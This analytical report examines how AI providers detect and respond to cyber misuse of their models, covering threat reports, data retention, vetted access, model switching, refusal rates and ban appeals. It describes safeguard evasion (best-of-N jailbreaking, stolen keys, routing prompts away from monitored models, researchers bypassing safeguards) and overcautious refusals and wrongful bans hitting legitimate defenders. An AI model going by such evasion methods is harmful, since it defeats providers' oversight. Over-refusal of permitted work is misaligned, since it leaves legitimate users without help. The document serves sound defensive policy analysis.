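| Not stated | GTG-20006, the ShinyHunters cases, GTG-50029 and GTG-10007 | Anthropic |

Only the chikungunya case clearly began with an automated check on a single request. "Internal investigations" could mean an investigator went looking for the activity or followed up an automated flag. The table also can't show that one method works better than another, because the main cyber cases in Anthropic's latest report are in the last row.

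Outside information led to three cases, including one in which most of the requests looked ordinary. In that case, North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false pretences. Anthropic classified 61% of their activity as building the visible parts of websites and apps, and another 26% as general programming. A legitimate developer might have almost the same history, since the deception was about who was doing the work.

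The other two operators revealed more in their requests. The person behind the Kenyan posts told Claude to make them look like spontaneous grassroots comment, but also used the same template to advertise shops. OpenAI alerted Anthropic after seeing related activity on its own service. The operator at the Central African radio station told Claude to put pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into news stories. He also asked it to name real people as militants, but Claude refused. Even so, Anthropic first identified that network after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner.

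Some of OpenAI's case studies mention outside evidence without explaining when OpenAI received it. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) concerns phishing by accounts whose activity fitted Chinese intelligence priorities. At least one ChatGPT account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. A separate OpenAI study on Korean-language malware, also titled *Cyber Operation* (2025), describes activity that overlapped with a report by the security company Trellix. In a third case, OpenAI (2025) saw Russian-speaking malware developers post evidence of their work in a criminal group's Telegram channel.

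These links are strong evidence, because very few honest customers would share an email address with a phishing campaign. But OpenAI could have found the account by searching for an address that another company had published, or its own monitors could have flagged the account before an investigator recognised the address. A provider that wanted to show how well its own checks work would need to report whether the flag or the address match came first.

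The ScopeCreep case is more informative about a provider's own monitoring. The developer designed the malware to avoid security software and disguise its traffic, but OpenAI still detected the activity. Precautions that hide a program from its victims don't hide the conversations in which a model helped write it. That gives a provider an advantage over the victim's security staff, as long as the developer uses a model the provider can monitor.

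Google also learns about attacks from the victims' side, through its incident-response business, Mandiant. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations as well as on activity in Gemini, Google's AI model. In its summary of the report, Google says it found an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. It believes an attacker developed the exploit with AI, and thinks that finding it may have prevented large-scale use. This is good evidence that Google can find an exploit, but it doesn't show that Google can recognise a malicious Gemini user. According to Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, the latest report in the series also covers misuse of tools that Google doesn't run.

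### What the reports leave out

The GTG-1002 case shows that spies can pose as security testers, and the ShinyHunters case shows that a stolen key can keep working for weeks. We can't tell from these cases how often either happens, because providers choose which cases to publish.

Anthropic says that its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Its September report describes only a handful of cyber groups, whereas the study of banned accounts covered 832 accounts in a year. The selection also changes from one report to the next. The contents page of OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), lists scams, influence operations and one case of "virtual targeting", but no section on malware or break-ins. This omission doesn't show that hackers had stopped using ChatGPT.

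The reports also leave out attackers who were never caught, so the published delays understate how long misuse goes undetected. Suppose ten groups misuse a model, and the provider catches four of them after an average of three weeks but never notices the other six. Its reports would truthfully give an average delay of three weeks, although most of the groups were never caught.

The people who get caught may also be unusually careless. Three Iranian propaganda teams used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location, then repeatedly told Claude where they worked. Anthropic notes in its discussion of biology that users who show malicious intent openly are often unsophisticated, since more capable ones can make their requests look beneficial. A detector built from published cases could therefore mainly catch users who reveal what they are doing.

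A provider's case study may end with a ban even though the operation continues. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where it isn't available. The operator returned within days. He changed the platform to send sensitive biology prompts to more permissive models, and set up a test that failed if one of those prompts reached Claude. Anthropic could have taken the disappearance of those prompts as a sign that the ban had worked.

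The reports don't count wrongful bans. A provider that bans ten honest testers for every attacker could publish the same case studies as one that bans none. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic doesn't disclose how many legitimate testing firms its detection flagged, although these firms also use AI agents for long stretches. Broader measures can also affect legitimate users. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, from August 2026, reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to scams in Poipet, a city in Cambodia, and blocked new registrations. If that block covers more than the known scammers, it will affect some ordinary residents.

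The reports also don't give the total amount of misuse, so readers can't calculate what share of it the providers detect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. That number could rise because more criminals were using ChatGPT, because OpenAI was catching a larger share of them, or because it published more cases. Martin similarly criticizes Anthropic's September report for giving no broader figures on the amount of misuse.

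Anthropic comes closest to providing a base rate in its section on biology. It searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. The search is useful because Anthropic started with a group of users and reported the harmless ones as well as the worrying ones. But it doesn't give the exact split, and a group selected by institution can't provide a base rate for Claude's users in general.

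Each company also sees only part of an attacker's work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages, alongside websites and social media accounts. Anthropic's figure of three weeks for the stolen key therefore measures only how long the attackers used that key, and their whole campaign may have been longer.

### Finding no misuse on Fable or Mythos

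Anthropic reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. All the hacking cases in its September report involved the older or less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The report's only case of misuse involving Fable or Mythos was an attempt to copy a model.

Anthropic's explanation is that these models have stronger safeguards, and some of its evidence supports this. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up when the safeguards degraded its results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. A researcher working on bird flu also stayed on two of Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic attributes to the classifiers on its stronger ones. Hackers have the same reason to avoid a model that keeps refusing, though neither of these cases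 involved a hacker. If that is why hackers are absent, the safeguards have moved them to other models, which helps only to the extent that those models are worse at hacking.

Attackers also had little opportunity to use these models. The report covers nine months, and Fable was available for at most the last three. Mythos was never open to the general public, so an attacker would have needed to pass vetting or take over an approved account. One criminal group, GTG-50020, tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

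The remaining possibility is that misuse took place and Anthropic missed it. The likelihood depends on what share of misuse its investigations catch, which Anthropic hasn't published. Suppose there were five independent campaigns on Fable. The chance of missing all five would be 1 in 100,000 if Anthropic had a 90% chance of catching each one by the time it wrote the report, and about one in three if it had a 20% chance.

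The other cases suggest that the chance of detecting recent activity could be low. An attacker who started using Fable in early August and went unnoticed for a month, as the hacktivist with the stolen keys may have done, would have been found too late to appear in the report. An attacker Fable's classifiers never blocked would also have triggered fewer alerts than one they blocked repeatedly, so the campaigns that got the most help from Fable might be the hardest to find.

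The statement is therefore some evidence that Fable's safeguards deter attackers, but it isn't enough to estimate how much misuse takes place. Anthropic could make it more informative by having testers stage attacks from ordinary Fable accounts without warning its investigators, then publishing how many attacks the investigators caught and how long it took.

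## Which company can see enough to judge

A provider's investigators can find misuse only in activity that they or their systems can examine, and many requests pass through other companies first. Suppose a tester at a bank asks the bank's in-house assistant to write an exploit and run it against a test copy of the payment system. The bank built the assistant on Claude, which it rents through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models.

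The bank knows the most about the tester and her task. It has her name, her job title, the work order for the test and a list of the systems it owns. The payment system's logs also record what the exploit did. The assistant sends her prompt to Amazon under the bank's account. Amazon knows which company is paying, but learns the tester's name or role only if the assistant includes them. If the test system also runs in Amazon's cloud, Amazon could in principle confirm that the bank rents it.

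Anthropic may not see the prompt. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that Amazon is the data processor on Bedrock, and that any prompts kept for safety monitoring stay in Amazon's environment. If the bank had bought the same model through Claude Platform on AWS, a different service on the same cloud, Anthropic would have processed the prompts itself. The table shows what each company can normally see when the provider processes the prompts.

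| | Bank (deployer) | Cloud platform | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply | Yes, if the assistant logs them | While they pass through it | Yes |
| End user | Name and login | Only what the bank sends | Only what the bank sends |
| Employer | Yes | The name on the cloud account | The name on the account, if it has one |
| Job role and work order | Yes | Only if the prompt mentions them | Only if the prompt mentions them |
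| Owner of the target | For the bank's own systems | For machines it rents out | Usually just an address |
| Result | In the target's logs | What returns to the model | What returns to the model |
| Similar activity elsewhere | No | Among its own customers | Among all customers whose data it processes |

The bank can check the tester's request against her work order in minutes, which no provider can do. But if someone used keys stolen from six companies to attack one target, each company would see only its own share of the attack. A provider that processed all six companies' requests could notice that the attacker's requests were related.

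An employer may also have a longer record than the provider uses for safety monitoring. Companies can retrieve staff activity through Anthropic's Compliance API. When employees run Claude Code on their own machines, the API stores the session transcripts for six years by default.

### Telling end users apart

Suppose 1,000 people use the bank's assistant through one API key, each sending 50 requests a week, and one of them uses all 50 of his requests for an attack. Those requests are 0.1% of the traffic under that key, so a provider that sees only the key could easily miss him. If it noticed him and banned the key, it would also cut off 999 legitimate users.

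OpenAI's remedy is the safety identifier, a string that stands for one end user and that the deployer sends with each of that user's requests. OpenAI advises deployers to create it by hashing (scrambling) the user's email address or internal user number, so that OpenAI can group the requests without receiving the person's name. It can then block one person instead of the whole organisation. If an organisation doesn't use identifiers and keeps sending high-risk requests, OpenAI warns it and can cut off its access to GPT-5, usually after seven days.

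User identifiers depend on the deployer's cooperation. OpenAI recommends them but doesn't require them, and they don't carry over between sessions or between its programming interfaces unless the deployer sends the same value again. Vercel, whose gateway passes developers' requests to AI models, tells developers to use a session ID for visitors who haven't signed in, so such a visitor may look like a new person in each session. A dishonest reseller could also give one attacker a hundred identifiers.

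A wrongful block is hard to undo, because OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier. The deployer has to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, but a legitimate user whom OpenAI blocked by mistake may need a new account. The guidance currently mentions blocking identifiers for suspicious biology or chemistry, so it isn't clear how much identifiers help against cyber misuse.

Anthropic has a similar system, called user profiles. A company that builds on Claude can attach a profile to each request, and Anthropic distinguishes individual users of the company's product from other companies to which it resells access. A profile can also record Anthropic's approval of the customer. On Claude Platform on AWS, the company can create a link that sends its customer to Anthropic's verification portal. This can give Anthropic a checked identity for someone it doesn't serve directly,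 which a hashed identifier can't.

### Joining accounts and setting limits

A customer approved for Anthropic's vetted access may use Claude through several clouds, where its accounts have unrelated numbers, so Anthropic asks the customer to link them. On Amazon's cloud, for example, an administrator creates a special role in the customer's account to prove that the customer controls it. Customers can link up to ten Amazon accounts or Google Cloud projects, then turn on their tier for each.

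Linking identifies the company behind an account, but it doesn't identify the employee or reveal the prompts. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, customers also have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location.

A deployer can also apply its knowledge of its own systems without sharing that knowledge with the provider. OpenAI advises members of Daybreak to specify which systems and actions they have authorized and to enforce those limits with scoped permission profiles. The bank could let its agent reach the test copy of the payment system but not the live one. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode that reviews actions needing elevated permissions before they run, and organisations can adapt the review policy to their work.

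These limits help when an honest tester makes a mistake or an agent strays from its task, but not against a malicious customer, who can write a profile that includes his victim. Like domain checks, they have no effect once someone copies an exploit out of the tool.

### Approved firms that serve customers

The problem grows when an approved security firm sells its services, because Anthropic has vetted the firm but not its clients. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product, which it divides into three types.

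| Type | What the customer can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | Accepting applications |
| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Accepting applications for Defense Access, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Use the product in any other way, such as prompting the model | Not yet available |

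The rules make sense as a response to Anthropic no longer knowing who the end user is. In a managed service, the person typing works for a firm that Anthropic has approved. That firm deals with the client directly and can ask for a contract before testing anything. Anthropic asks who operates the model, what customers receive, and which company officer is responsible.

In a constrained product, the firm decides what the model does, so a customer can't tell a malware analyser to write malware, but he can still choose what to submit. An attacker might upload his own program to learn whether the product recognises it, then change the program and try again, much as GTG-20006 did with security products. Because Anthropic requires data retention here, its monitors might notice a series of slightly different files, although an antivirus company might submit a similar series.

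An unconstrained product would let a stranger write the prompts while Anthropic knew only the firm offering it. Customers of some third-party platforms can instead apply directly to Anthropic, through a link from the platform, for either of the two lower tiers. This gives Anthropic some of the missing information but requires another application.

### The case for keeping prompts

Many businesses have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts and responses. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't later compare that request with others, so it loses most of what it could learn from account history.

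Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, including Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until a version gets past the safeguards. If each version had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 300 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. With the earlier attempts on record, a monitor can check them together instead of judging each prompt in isolation, and can stop the attacker after the first few dozen.

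Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Together, the questions might reveal an attack. But a hired security tester could easily ask both, so a provider can use the longer record to decide what to investigate, but not to establish who the user is.

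Thirty days can also be too short. In the earlier example of Wald's test, a careless attacker needed about 44 sessions to reach the threshold. At one session a day, the provider would have only 30 on record, with an average total of 4.6 against a threshold of 6.8. The provider could keep the running total after deleting the prompts, but a reviewer could then no longer check it against the old conversations.

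### The case for confidentiality

Storing prompts from security work is unusually risky because a tester's conversation may contain an unpatched flaw, a working exploit, the client's name and the address of the vulnerable server. Anyone who stole a provider's stored prompts would get tested attacks on systems that were still vulnerable. Deleting the prompts after 30 days limits how many can be stolen, but some flaws take longer than that to fix. Hugging Face's staff kept their intruder's log on their own machines for a similar reason.

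Retention also burdens honest customers more than attackers. Someone using a stolen key doesn't care about the owner's confidentiality, but a bank may have to notify its customers and change contracts before another company can store its data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some regulated companies must restrict the reading of certain material, such as drug-safety reports and privileged legal documents, to their own trained staff.

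By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the content the company keeps. A small group of approved reviewers may see content automated systems have flagged, and a log they can't alter records each time they do.

Zero-retention agreements have exceptions too. Anthropic may still keep flagged conversations for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report them.

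The main argument for letting reviewers read conversations is accuracy, because they can then confirm misuse and clear users whom the monitor flagged by mistake. At the hypothetical detector's 4.3% precision, more than nine in ten flagged accounts would need clearing.

Anthropic's vetted access requires retention by default, but an organisation with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use zero retention for its internal work on every model in the programme. These organisations get both looser safeguards and less monitoring, so the exemption's safety depends heavily on how well Anthropic selects them.

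Vetted access normally requires human review of automated safety flags, but Bedrock doesn't yet support this review, according to Anthropic's October rules. Bedrock customers therefore need an exemption to get vetted access. A company with good evidence of its identity and work could miss out because of the cloud it chose.

### Letting customers keep the data

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic tries to preserve the longer record without storing it itself. The customer stores prompts and responses in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of that activity for signs of serious misuse, including work on offensive cyber capabilities and stolen credentials. When they find something, they create a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can load into its usual monitoring software.

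Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the cases contain no prompts or responses, and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the stored conversations. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the safeguards. Abdullahi (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Eligible organisations, including those on Bedrock, have been able to join a public beta since 23 November. Under its October rules for vetted access, Anthropic plans to admit Bedrock customers who use the system once it is available.

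This lets the people who have the work orders decide. The bank's security team could quickly clear the tester in the example, or discover that nobody had ordered the test. It also works well when a key is stolen, because the key's owner is best placed to recognise work that isn't its own.

Alerting the customer works badly if the customer is the attacker. A front company would receive alerts about its own operation, learn which behaviour had triggered them, and report back that everything was legitimate. An insider on the security team could do the same with alerts about himself. Limiting the system to eligible organisations reduces the risk from front companies but not from insiders.

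Anthropic accepted a gap in monitoring while it built Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it called 30-day retention "essential" for detecting attacks that span several requests. It later let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until the new system was ready. Anthropic may have trusted those customers, but that wouldn't help it detect someone using a key stolen from one of them.

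OpenAI's version lets the provider see slightly more. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing checks for these customers are run on each interaction separately. A new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions. The customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity, which they can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to start a wider rollout in September.

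OpenAI can therefore act against a customer who ignores alerts about himself, but its staff can't read the conversation to see whether an alert is right. A wrongly flagged tester has to appeal and may have to share the material she wanted to keep private. Neither company said in its announcement whether the automated systems compare one customer's activity with another's. If they don't, they could miss someone like the hacktivist who rotated among stolen keys, because each key owner's storage would hold only part of the attack.

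### Requests without a stored history

Even when a provider can inspect every request, it may not know which ones belong together. Some software sends stateless requests, which means the provider doesn't keep the conversation between requests and the software resends any history each time.

OpenAI's monitoring of AI agents can do more when it can connect requests from the same conversation. The system looks for agents that exceed their instructions, such as by moving or destroying data, rather than for malicious users. If the software uses one of three methods that preserve context, OpenAI can recognise a later request as part of the same conversation and block it. Otherwise, the system still monitors each request and can alert the deployer, but it doesn't automatically stop the conversation. This monitoring doesn't cover Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, although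 other safety checks do.

The deployer can have these alerts sent to its own team. For zero-retention requests, OpenAI leaves out the short description of the reason, but this removes little information because the description comes from the alert's category, which the deployer still receives. The deployer needs its own logs to find out what the agent did.

### Models that no provider can watch

A user who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware avoids all of these checks. No provider receives the prompts or has an account to ban. The only company likely to see anything is the one being attacked, in its logs, after the attack has begun.

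Such models can already do work that is useful to attackers. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash built 43 of 51 exploits when given a proof of concept that was already close to an attack. GLM 5.3 never refused, so an attacker wouldn't need a jailbreak to get it to try.

These results reduce the value of a refusal. If a provider refuses to turn public proofs of concept into exploits and attackers switch to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the refusals would prevent at most 8 of 51 exploits, or about 16%, at the rate in the study. For a provider that thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, that raises the threshold for blocking an account from a 1% chance that it is malicious to about 6%. An account flagged by the hypothetical detector, with a 4.3% chance of being malicious, would then fall below the threshold.

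The calculation applies to known flaws, where the attacker starts with a lot of help. It doesn't show that an open-weight model can match Astra at finding and exploiting unknown ones. The hackers in Anthropic's September report also kept using Claude, so they evidently benefited from it, whether through greater ability, convenience or free use of stolen keys.

Provider-side checks therefore protect most when the provider's model can do something open-weight models can't. In its August post, OpenAI wrote that it expected offensive capabilities to spread and that defenders had less and less time to prepare. As open-weight models improve, refusing an attacker will prevent less harm, but a defender who relies on the provider's model will lose just as much time when it refuses her.

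## What to do when the judgement is uncertain

A provider that can't tell whether a user is an attacker has options between full help and a ban. According to Astra's system card, if an account looks risky, OpenAI may monitor it more closely, block more of its requests, prompt the user to apply for vetted access, remove advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Anthropic often sends a flagged request to a weaker model.

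| Response | Cost to a wrongly flagged defender | What an attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Partial answer without working code | The time to write the rest herself | The explanation |
| Weaker model | Poorer work, and perhaps a second refusal | Whatever the weaker model will do |
| Pause until the user reviews the task | A delay, or a lost task where the software can't resume | Everything, if he is the one who approves it |
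| Identity check | Some privacy, and her access if her documents fail | His access, if he has a genuine or borrowed identity |
| Stricter refusals for the account | Most dual-use help | Help with harmless tasks, and the usual limits on any other account |
| Invitation to apply for vetted access | Paperwork and a wait | His current access, if he ignores it |
| Loss of advanced cyber capabilities | The tools she needs most | Ordinary coding help |
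| Suspension or ban | All her work with the model, including work unrelated to security | Other accounts and other companies' models |

A provider can tolerate more mistakes when its response is mild. An account flagged by the hypothetical detector has a 4.3% chance of being malicious. Suppose wrongly banning a defender does 1 unit of harm and letting an attacker through does 20. The expected harm is then 0.96 units from a ban and 0.86 from doing nothing. Suppose also that switching the account to a weaker model does a defender a twentieth as much harm as a ban and prevents half of the attacker's harm. The expected harm is then about 0.48 units, less than from either alternative. But if the switch prevented none of the attacker's harm, leaving the account alone would be better.

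Sometimes a provider has to cut off every user because it can't tell them apart. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to find several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

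### Stricter refusals for risky accounts

OpenAI trained Astra with an adjustable boundary for cybersecurity requests. On accounts OpenAI assesses as higher risk, Astra refuses most of the dual-use help it would normally give.

This probably makes little difference to requests for exploits, which Astra rarely completes on an ordinary account. A defender is more likely to lose milder help, such as explanations of flaws, which Astra almost never refused to give in Saebo and colleagues' tests.

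An attacker can get the usual boundary back by opening a new account, unless and until OpenAI rates that one as risky too. A defender could do the same, but she would lose her account's history and might look as if she were evading a restriction. OpenAI's description of the stricter boundary doesn't include how many accounts it applies to, how often OpenAI chooses the wrong ones, or whether OpenAI notifies users. A defender who isn't notified might assume that the model had become less helpful and not think to appeal.

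### Switching to a weaker model

When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 or 5.1, a Claude Opus model usually answers it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, a label shows which model answered, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Developers who use the API get only a refusal unless they set up the switch in advance. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar arrangement for Opus 5 and 5.5, where requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and scans of compiled programs may go to Opus 4.8.

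Anthropic expects Opus to give a helpful answer to most legitimate requests that Fable blocks. That may be true of debugging, but it is less likely for exploit work. Opus 4.8 refused most requests for proofs of concept in Saebo and colleagues' tests, so a defender who needed one and was blocked by Fable would usually be refused again.

Switching from Fable to Opus denies an attacker only what Fable can do and Opus can't. When Anthropic checked the Amazon researchers' findings, it found that Opus 4.8 and other less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Sending the request for that demonstration to a weaker model would have protected people only if the weaker model refused it.

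The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a defender can trigger a switch without typing anything suspicious. For example, an incident responder might trigger one by attaching a log. In principle, an intruder could also leave alarming text in files so that the victim's best model stops helping.

### How often Fable switches

According to Anthropic's figure from Fable 5's launch in June, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch (The Hacker News, 2026). This figure includes correct switches as well as mistaken ones, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also averages over all users, many of whom never ask about security. If security work made up 3% of sessions, Fable could have switched in every one of them and the total could still have been below 5%.

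SecurityBrief quotes a practitioner whose team found that legitimate security prompts triggered a switch far more often than Anthropic's 5% figure suggested. Terms from routine defensive work, such as "CVEs" and "impact analysis", often set it off. The practitioner gives no count and mistakes the 5% for a false-positive rate, but the complaint is plausible.

Benchmarks give a better idea of how often the switch is a mistake, because nobody running one is trying to break into anything. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 switch on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. All of those switches affected a legitimate user, but some of the tasks may have covered subjects that Anthropic meant to block, and test questions are often more technical than everyday requests.

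Anthropic has published enough to estimate what share of biology-related switches were mistakes. In August, it rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should block and retrained the classifier, which cut these switches by about 85% in testing. It reports that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. If the new version catches all such research that the old version caught, at least about 85% of the old switches were mistakes, even if every block of dual-use research counts as correct.

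The cybersecurity figures don't allow the same calculation. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised Claude Code users about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than under the previous safeguards, and also described this as 60% fewer false positives. But some of the drop comes from a change in policy, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. A request to find a flaw might have been correctly blocked in August and permitted in September without the classifier getting any better at recognising attackers. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

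Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic describes its safeguards as equally strong. If the 55% is relative to Fable 5.1, and applies to the same kind of request as the earlier reduction from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, then Fable 5.2 intervenes about 18% as often as Fable 5 did. Neither reduction shows how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

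### Trying again after a refusal

A defender who rewords a refused request can end up with a record like an attacker's. Yet Anthropic tells Fable users that editing the message before retrying often helps. An honest user who follows this advice starts to produce the same pattern as best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic's monitors look for.

The number of attempts is better evidence of malice than whether a user retries at all. Suppose 40% of blocked defenders and 80% of blocked attackers try again. The likelihood ratio for retrying is then only 2. If 1 in 1,000 defenders and 1 in 10 attackers make more than 50 attempts, the ratio for doing so is 100. A provider that waits for a long series of attempts will make fewer mistakes, but it gives each attacker 50 tries.

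To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some refusals. It bills for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier AI development classifiers block before the model produces any output, but not for cyber requests blocked at that point. Anthropic explains that the billed categories have its lowest false-positive rates, which implies that its cyber classifiers block legitimate requests more often. For billed requests of the same length, an attacker who tries 300 times pays 100 times as much as a defender who tries three times, unless the attacker is using a stolen key, in which case the key's owner pays.

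A stricter boundary can make a legitimate user look riskier. Suppose a tester makes 100 requests a week, and the model refuses 10 under the ordinary boundary and 80 under the stricter one. If the provider treats refusals as a sign of risk, her risk score will rise even though her requests haven't changed. The provider can prevent this by scoring her requests against the ordinary boundary, even when the stricter one applies to her account.

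Rewording a blocked request and retrying it would also be better evidence of malice if most defenders responded to a block in other ways. Anthropic lets users report a mistaken block through a "Send feedback" option, and uses the reports to narrow its classifiers. It also directs blocked security professionals to its vetted access programme. But a report doesn't unblock the request, and a vetting decision can take days, so a defender dealing with an intrusion has a good reason to keep trying.

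### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes ban counts every six months. The latest figures come from its Transparency Hub (2026), and the earlier ones from the January 2026, August 2025 and February 2025 editions.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
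| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The latest figures don't show how many bans were mistakes. Reviewers reversed 0.37% of the bans, but there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100. If all bans were mistaken as often as the appealed ones were reversed, about 1.2 million were wrong. That is probably too high, because someone with thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal for each one. If instead only 20% of wrongly banned users appealed and reviewers recognised half of those mistakes, the 42,000 reversals would imply 420,000 wrongful bans, or 3.7% of the total.

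Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. The published counts are consistent with Anthropic making a larger share of mistakes as it banned more accounts, or with it becoming better at correcting them. Reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody appealed could help Anthropic find out which happened. A sample of 1,000 would easily distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 10%, if the reviewers judged the cases accurately.

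The totals also show very little about security workers, because they cover every kind of violation. Users can be banned for opening an account from an unsupported location or for being under 18, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). Anthropic banned 2.14 million accounts in 2025. The 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' study of malicious cyber activity, most of which covers the same year, equal about 0.04% of that total. Even if half of all cyber bans were mistakes, the overall error rate might barely change. The figures also leave out refusals, switches to a weaker model and other measures short of a ban.

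OpenAI's description of account enforcement in Astra's system card gives no counts of bans, appeals or reversals. In *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, one user complains of losing several days of study and personal projects while an appeal went unanswered. Nobody has confirmed the complaint, but it describes a harm that a reversal rate doesn't measure, since a successful appeal can't restore the lost time.

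A ban can also affect people who have done nothing a provider would question. Another unconfirmed complaint, alpinisme's *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, describes about 70 people at an agricultural technology company losing their Claude accounts at once. The emails looked like notices of individual bans, so the poster first looked for a cause in their own recent activity. The company's administrators had received no warning either.

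### Notice and reasons

Fable 5 originally had some hidden safeguards that restricted help with developing frontier language models. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, frb1 reproduces Anthropic's explanation to developers. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

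But a user who doesn't know about a safeguard can't report its mistakes or take the work elsewhere. After complaints, Anthropic decided to show a notice whenever these safeguards switched models and to give API users a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

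Telling users in detail why a request was blocked helps them get around safeguards. OpenAI told its outside testers which stage of Astra's safeguards had blocked a request, and reports that this let them probe likely weak points far more systematically than they could have through the ordinary product. Naming only the general category, such as exploit development, reveals much less, especially when the provider has already published its categories.

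A general reason can still help a defender. Anthropic blocks penetration testing on Fable 5 because it doesn't yet have good enough controls to limit such work to trustworthy users. A tester who read a notice explaining this would learn that Anthropic blocks everyone's penetration testing and that she should apply for vetted access. An attacker would learn only what he could already read on Anthropic's website.

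Bans are harder to explain because the evidence may be a link between accounts. If a provider revealed that an account shared a payment card with a banned one, a fraudster would use a different card next time. The provider could instead name the rule the user broke and the approximate date of the activity. A security tester could then respond by showing a contract for the work, and an attacker would learn less about how the provider found him.

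Anthropic also uses identity checks when it is uncertain about an account. TechCrunch (2026) reports that the checks apply to a "small subset" of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and that an employee described the June policy as an update to the appeals process. Anthropic may collect a selfie and a digital template of the user's face. The checks could clear a real person whose account Anthropic had mistaken for a fake one.

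In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act applies to companies that store content for their users. If such a company suspends an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must tell the user what facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to accept complaints about such decisions for at least six months, and bars them from deciding those complaints by automated means alone.

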